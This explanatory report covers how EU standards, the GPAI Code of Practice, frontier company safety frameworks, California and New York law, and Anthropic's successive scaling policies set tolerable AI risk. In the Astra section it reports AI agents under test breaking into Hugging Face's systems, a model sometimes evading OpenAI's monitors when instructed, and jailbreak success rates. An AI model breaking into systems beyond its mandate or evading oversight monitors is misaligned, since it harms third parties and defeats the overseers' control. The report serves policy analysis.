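### What the draft standard leaves to providers

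The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, is a draft standard meant to support Article 9. It requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk and evaluate the system against them, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider's management needs a policy for setting the criteria, with one process for individual risks and another for the overall risk.

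Like ISO/IEC's Guide 51, the draft ties acceptable risk to society's current values. It gives slightly more detail than the guide on how to identify those values, noting that consultation helps bring different views into the criteria. Charities, advocacy groups or ombudspersons may represent affected people whom a provider can't easily reach.

Fundamental rights are hard to fit into this scheme. The draft keeps Guide 51's definition of risk but also counts interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person suffers no damage or never finds out. Amsterdam planned to run every welfare applicant's data through Smart Check, so if that interfered with privacy, the probability of harm was 100%, whatever the system's error rate. The question was then whether the interference was justified, which lawyers decide by asking whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

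The draft recognises part of this problem by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe, from qualified rights, which the law allows some interference with. But a provider can't prove by testing that a system will never infringe an absolute right, just as Amsterdam couldn't prove with a pilot that its model did not discriminate. According to the contents list in the German standards institute's edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft has an annex with guidance on setting criteria for interference with rights. The annex is labelled "informative", so the guidance is advice rather than a requirement.

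CEN-CENELEC's committee released the draft for comment in May 2026, about 15 months after the target date. DIN accepted comments from the German public between 11 September and 11 November. CEN expects to publish the final standard on 30 March 2027, which would give providers of stand-alone systems about eight months to apply it before the rules start. The text can still change, and following it will create no legal presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it.

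### Should a standards committee settle questions of rights?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the political legitimacy or the expertise to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Technology industry insiders fill most of the seats, few of them have experience with human rights, and outside groups have little chance to take part. Research for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which they cite, found that civil society groups often lack money for the work, fail to meet eligibility rules, or have little influence once admitted. The price of the draft can also be an obstacle, since DIN's edition costs at least €173.40. The Commission did ask the standards bodies to involve civil society and bring in expertise on fundamental rights.

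There is also a good case for delegation, because the Act covers exam marking, emergency calls, border control and much else, and no parliament could write a sensible error limit for each. Engineers know which measurements are possible and how large a test has to be. A committee can also revise a standard without reopening the law, which took more than three years to pass. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that governments will have to share regulation with private bodies in some form, a view they describe as widespread among scholars of regulation.

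The standards were so late that legislators had to postpone the law, so speed, usually another argument for delegation, has not been an advantage here. Expertise is a better argument, but it covers only part of the problem. Engineers can explain how to measure the gap in how often men and women are wrongly flagged, and how many people a pilot needs to detect a gap of 20%, but they have no special knowledge of whether a 20% gap is tolerable.

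CEN-CENELEC's committee has avoided the worst form of the objection by not setting levels of acceptable risk. But this leaves providers to choose the levels without having to publish a draft and invite comments, as the committee did. Providers have even less claim to speak for society, and they save money when the limit is lenient.

The Commission could instead publish proposed limits for public comment, as Britain's nuclear regulator did in the 1980s. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and allows it to adopt common specifications where standards fall short. For emergency-call software, it could consult patients and ambulance services, publish a maximum rate of missed cases, and tighten it as the software improved. People would still disagree about the limit, but they would know who had set it.

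### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 9 depends on a system having an intended purpose, which a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model lacks, so the Act has separate rules for these models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how they can do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code is voluntary. Developers may rely on it to show how they meet their obligations, but it carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of compliance.

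Under the Code's Measure 4.1, developers write and justify their own criteria for accepting each systemic risk. For the main risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They may also add estimates of the risk itself.

A developer might define tier 1 for cyberattacks as helping a novice carry out known attacks, tier 2 as breaking into weakly defended networks unaided, and tier 3 as breaking into well-defended ones. If its model is in tier 2, the developer has to explain why the risk that remains after releasing it with the chosen safeguards is acceptable. It also has to include a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before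 going further with the model.

The Code goes further than Article 9 in one respect, by requiring the developer to explain to the Commission's AI Office why its criteria make the risk acceptable. But the developer still chooses the tiers and decides which is too dangerous. If its next model reaches tier 3, the developer has to define a tier 4, but the Code does not forbid releasing the model with stronger safeguards. Frontier companies had already written such tiers into their own policies before the Code existed.

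The Code also relies on the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino found vague. Developers recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, they are largely measured against their own practices.

Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company answers for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published on 28 October, examines how to interpret it. Developers must assign four responsibilities:

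- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company handles systemic risk;
- risk ownership, which means managing particular risks;
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking their work;
- risk assurance, which means giving the company's leaders an independent view of whether the process works.

The people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because it finds that they most need clarifying, more than a year after the Code appeared. It interprets the Code based on its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a checklist.

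Clear responsibility can prevent confusion like that over Britain's facial recognition database, where the Home Office, police chiefs and individual forces could each regard the bias as partly someone else's problem. A named risk owner at an AI company would find that harder. But naming an owner does not determine how much risk they may accept, and the owner still works for the company that wants to release the model.

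The Commission is the outside check on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them and, if necessary, order a model off the EU market. But to reject a developer's criteria as too lenient, it would have to decide how much systemic risk is too much, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure.

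## Frontier AI companies: turning tolerated risk into capability thresholds

Before experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, frontier AI companies had already promised to set limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

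*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, explains that companies need not state their thresholds as probabilities of harm. They could also define them by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. Most chose capabilities, which are easier to test than the probability of harm.

More companies signed later, but not all signatories kept the promise to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published one and six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published a framework.

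### What four companies promise

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all name disasters to prevent, but they differ in how precisely they describe those disasters and in what the company must do when a model becomes capable of causing one.

| Framework | Outcomes to prevent | Numbers for harm | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm from biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
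| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research or loss of control | None | Safeguards and tighter security |
| Meta, 2025 | Named catastrophes, such as automated break-ins at well-protected companies or widespread fraud | None | Cutting risk to "moderate levels" before release; stopping development if safeguards fail |
| xAI, August 2025 | Attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system |

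OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most specific about capabilities. A model is High for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

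Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 version, a model reached the level for cyberattacks if it could provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the framework didn't define "severe". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 added lower levels that prompt an earlier assessment and raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard covers attacks by insiders and well-funded criminals as well as ordinary hackers.

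Meta's method is closest to STPA, because it starts with an outcome and works back to what a model would have to do. One of its outcomes is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them. The scenario for that outcome covers flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. But Meta counts a threshold as crossed only if its model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, so a model that only matched a competitor's would not cross it.

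xAI's framework has clear numbers and a weak response. The company promises only that it "may" shut a system down, and only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". Its draft framework also had specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber abilities above those thresholds, and published a final framework without them in August. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found a similar deletion at OpenAI. An early version of its framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks, and OpenAI later removed the figure. Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

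### OpenAI reaches its own Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, was Critical for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

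The framework required OpenAI to halt further development in this case until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework itself specified none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

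OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Another reason for caution was that, earlier that summer, AI agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and that monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

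The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

This had practical effects, since OpenAI delayed its most valuable product and paid for extra monitoring. But the company paused only part of the work, and the break-in caused some of the delay. OpenAI also used the same post to set out the two dangers that a Critical model's safeguards must cover, misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and to judge Astra's safeguards sufficient. The MASAI breast-screening researchers, by contrast, published their margin before the results came in.

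The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 30 such prompts would still have a 93% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that block harmful exchanges and monitors for suspicious accounts. Astra made no attempt to break into forbidden systems in a test where the previous model tried in 56% of runs. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

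OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk or a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders could examine the test results but not check the conclusion against such a limit.

### Severity without probability

OpenAI's framework gives a severity, thousands of deaths, but no probability. A company's leaders could adopt the same text whether they would accept a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of that harm each year.

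Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, found this gap in all twelve frameworks they assessed. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion could range from 0%, if the company did not mention it, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

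Companies did especially badly on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Most described in words the harm they wanted to avoid, but none combined a severity with a probability or documented how it had chosen its tolerance. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on the tolerance. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

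The percentages are less reliable than these findings, since another assessor could weight the criteria differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores from Stelling and colleagues measure what a company promises in writing, so a careful company does badly if its document is short, and a company can do well even if it breaks its promises.

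Companies' commitments to halt development are hard to assess, and two reviews differ on xAI's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight of them, not including xAI's. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's heavily qualified commitment to halt a score of 50%, the same as OpenAI's and the highest any company received.

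They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance. Companies could improve their governance by copying one another, but none has yet written a good risk tolerance to copy.

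### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerated risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a way to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold for a particular harm. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to that harm. They use it to look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

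Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with mass casualties, and analysts expect five groups a year to attempt one. When the probabilities are small, the model adds about five times as much to the yearly chance of an attack as it adds to each group's chance of success. The permitted increase per attempt is therefore

1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points.

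If 1% of attempts would succeed without the model, no more than 1.002% may succeed with it.

A company might try to measure the increase by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then counting how many complete a harmless version of the task. With 100 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 1% to about 10%. That rise is 4,500 times the permitted 0.002 percentage points, and would increase the yearly chance of an attack from about 5% to 41%. The trial would need nearly 400 million people in each group to detect the permitted rise.

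Breaking the attack into stages reduces the number of people a trial needs, but the number is still impractically large. OpenAI's tests cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If attackers have a 40% chance of getting through each stage, about 1% get through all five. To stay within the tolerated risk, a model that helps with only one stage can raise the chance of passing it from 40% to no more than about 40.08%. Detecting that increase would take about six million people in each group.

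A small trial therefore can't show that a model is within the limit, but analysts can still use the limit to choose a capability threshold. Suppose experts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through the hardest laboratory work would raise the success rate from 1% to 3%, which is 1,000 times the permitted increase. The company would set its threshold below that level of ability, and any model above the threshold would need safeguards that remove at least 99.9% of the added danger. The experts could easily have overestimated the increase by a factor of ten, but it would still be 100 times the limit.

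The limit in this example applies to a single model. If five companies released similar models and had to share the 1 in 10,000, each model could add only 0.0004 percentage points per attempt. Someone would have to divide the allowance among them, as the Concorde regulators divided theirs among a hundred possible failures.

Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in starting from risk, besides the usual benefit of fixing a limit beforehand. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas if it sets capability thresholds separately for each, it may accept far more danger from one than from the other. A limit on risk also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

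The main objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to base them on, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know most about terrorists. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. They also want regulators to check the figures.

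For now, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company would rely mainly on capability thresholds, and a risk estimate above the limit might oblige it to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is sensible while estimates are so rough, because a strict rule would mostly reward companies for estimating their risks optimistically. But it also allows a company to exceed its own limit after giving notice, so the limit's effect depends largely on whether the board or regulator can refuse.

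The proposal also does not set the first number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body treated a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous goods, while a Swiss office set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion. Anyone borrowing a figure from another industry would therefore still have to choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that choice.

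### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to replace yes-or-no capability thresholds with probabilities that analysts can update. They criticise companies for using words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, and for leaving unclear how skilled an attacker they have in mind. They propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows how one fact changes the probability of another.

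A network with three nodes is enough to show how this works. The first node is whether a model can break into well-defended companies unaided, the second is whether it passes a hacking test, and the third is whether criminals cause a billion-dollar loss within a year. Suppose experts begin with a 20% probability that the model has the ability. They put the yearly chance of the loss at 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, which gives an overall risk of

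0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%.

The model then passes the test. Capable models pass 90% of the time, and others pass 10% of the time by luck or because they have seen the answers. The probability that this one is capable rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%,

and the risk of the loss rises to about 3.8%. If the limit were 2%, the test result would have taken the model over it, although nobody yet knew for certain what the model could do. OpenAI was in a similar position on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical but had not confirmed it.

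Real networks would have many more nodes, such as ones for the attacker's skill and the victim's defences. Where data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's opinion as if it were a small sample. For example, an estimate that 5% of attacks succeed, weighted as 20 observations, counts as one success in 20. If investigators then record six successes in 30 real attacks, the combined estimate becomes seven in 50, or 14%.

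Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. They chose a common crime partly because they think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks. In January 2026 they wrote that an AI system capable of breaking into a fully patched network from start to finish was a low-probability event. Astra's Critical rating eight months later suggests that companies were right to prepare for such attacks, but it doesn't weaken the case for also tracking ordinary fraud, which needs much less capable models.

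A Bayesian network makes assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the 5% or the 20% instead of arguing about the word "meaningful". But if the experts are wrong about how often criminals will try, the answer will be wrong too, however precise it looks. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a particular threshold, and someone would still have to choose the 2%.

### Marginal risk

Companies have good reasons for judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, instead of total risk. Some people would attempt cyberattacks even if no AI company existed, so it makes little sense to hold a developer responsible for all of them. If a free model already gives criminals certain instructions, a company that withholds the same instructions protects nobody and makes its product less useful to defenders. Koessler and colleagues also prefer to measure only the increase in risk when AI worsens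 an existing danger. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% before capable AI, and a company may release any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. Three models each add 0.4 points.

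| | Chance after release | Increase since the previous release | Increase since before capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.4% | 0.4 points: passes | 0.4 points: passes |
| Second model | 1.8% | 0.4 points: passes | 0.8 points: fails |
| Third model | 2.2% | 0.4 points: passes | 1.2 points: fails |

With a moving baseline, all three models pass even though the danger more than doubles. Ziosi and colleagues warned about this kind of unnoticed increase. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that comparison with earlier AI models can gradually normalise a risk that people would have called intolerable at the start.

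OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the test does not become more lenient as AI improves. Its baseline for safeguards can move. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time of the SaferAI assessment had a similar clause.

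These conditions are stricter than matching the competition, but they make the least careful developer's safeguards the minimum for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 80%. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the rival's model anyway, and lower its own rate to 85%. If another rival then released a model that stopped 50%, OpenAI could use the same argument to go down to 60%.

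Koessler and colleagues describe an even worse version, in which companies count the models they expect competitors to release. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. One company can't solve this problem alone, since its restraint may achieve little if the others show none. A regulator could solve it by fixing the baseline year and limiting the total increase in risk from all companies' models.

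### What California and New York require

California and New York have both passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

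New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, applied to "critical harm" and started at a higher number of victims.

| | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

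An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under either law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get the most attention, and that its other safety measures deal with smaller harms.

SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which dangers a large developer must address in a published framework. It sets no limit on how likely those dangers may be. A developer chooses its own thresholds, but it must explain how it sets and assesses them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Jackson and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they describe it as obliging developers to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

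The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it did not state what probability was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definition and replaces the prohibition with disclosure requirements.

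Disclosure can still make a voluntary promise legally binding. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promised to block 99% of dangerous requests would violate its framework by blocking 98%, while one that promised "appropriate" safeguards could block 80% and still argue that it had complied.

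## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: limits revised as models approached them

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework for frontier AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has revised the policy eight times since. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many other companies modelled their own frameworks on it. Because Anthropic publishes each version, outsiders can see how its limits changed as its models approached them.

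### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic set capability thresholds that triggered required safeguards, but never stated an acceptable level as a probability. For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, the company had to adopt AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers.

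Version 2.2 also set out what Anthropic would do if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete it. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The company expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

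If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 exception was much narrower. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

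Anthropic could also change the policy itself without a regulator's agreement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

### Nine versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
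| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; drops tests specified in advance; allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI-research threshold in two; drops a promise to define each safety level's tests by the time models reach the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
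| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; introduces Risk Reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI-research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
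| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Makes the AI-research threshold harder to cross; guarantees full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of the early revisions relaxed rules that Anthropic had just broken or would soon have to meet. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations in the next version of the policy. The policy had also required tests to show that a model was well short of a threshold, with a sixfold margin in computing power. Anthropic had failed to design some tests to show this, and it removed the margin. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time and narrowed the list of attackers those protections had to stop.

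Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each of these changes. Frequent deadlines had led teams to rush their tests, nobody could yet predict a sixfold margin with confidence, and very few employees could steal a model. But the company that had to meet the requirements also decided when they were unreasonable.

Other revisions are harder to classify as stricter or more lenient. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new biological weapons if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough, which makes the threshold stricter. But the model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold more lenient.

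### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the policy and dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

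Version 2.2 required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research to have, at a minimum, security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Version 3.0 makes that level of security a recommendation to the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what others do. Williams and Freund conclude that the company weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing ones.

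Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. If four companies, including Anthropic, were about to build such a model, and just one of the other three could not make that case, neither commitment would apply. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but the policy would not require it to.

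Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models (marginal risk), the board and the Trust must approve it too.

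Under the old policy, Anthropic had already weighed benefits when it chose the required safeguards. Under version 3.0, it weighs them again once the model exists and the company wants to use it. This makes the policy more flexible, but it loses the main advantage of fixing pass marks before a medical trial, which is that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

### Why the company rewrote it

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

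Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes the company calling them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives the example of the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

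Karnofsky also thought the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anyone assessing a model would therefore have known that finding it had crossed a threshold could halt the company's work.

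Any limit with consequences creates an incentive to understate the risk, and Anthropic's limits did too. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, would save money by classifying a catastrophic failure as a minor one. In aviation, a regulator checks the classification and the consequences stay in place. Anthropic had no such regulator and could remove the consequences by itself.

The collective action argument is a good reason for an exception, but version 2.2 already had one. Williams and Freund reply that relying on that exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They would rather a company openly drop a promise than leave in place one it won't honor.

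### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled rate of progress

The threshold for AI research is meant to identify when AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. If that happened, every other danger the policy covers could arrive before the safeguards against it.

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | It can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower threshold | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
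| 2.1 and 2.2, upper threshold | It can cause two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.0 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | It could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped significantly |

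On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company had already begun publishing reports on that risk for its most capable models and continued this work, but the policy no longer required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

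The remaining threshold depends on what it means to double the rate of progress. Version 2.2 measures progress in effective computing power, which combines bigger training runs with better methods. It estimates that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold and that improvements made after the main training run were worth about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give

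4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year.

Two years of such progress is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which the policy rounds to 1,000.

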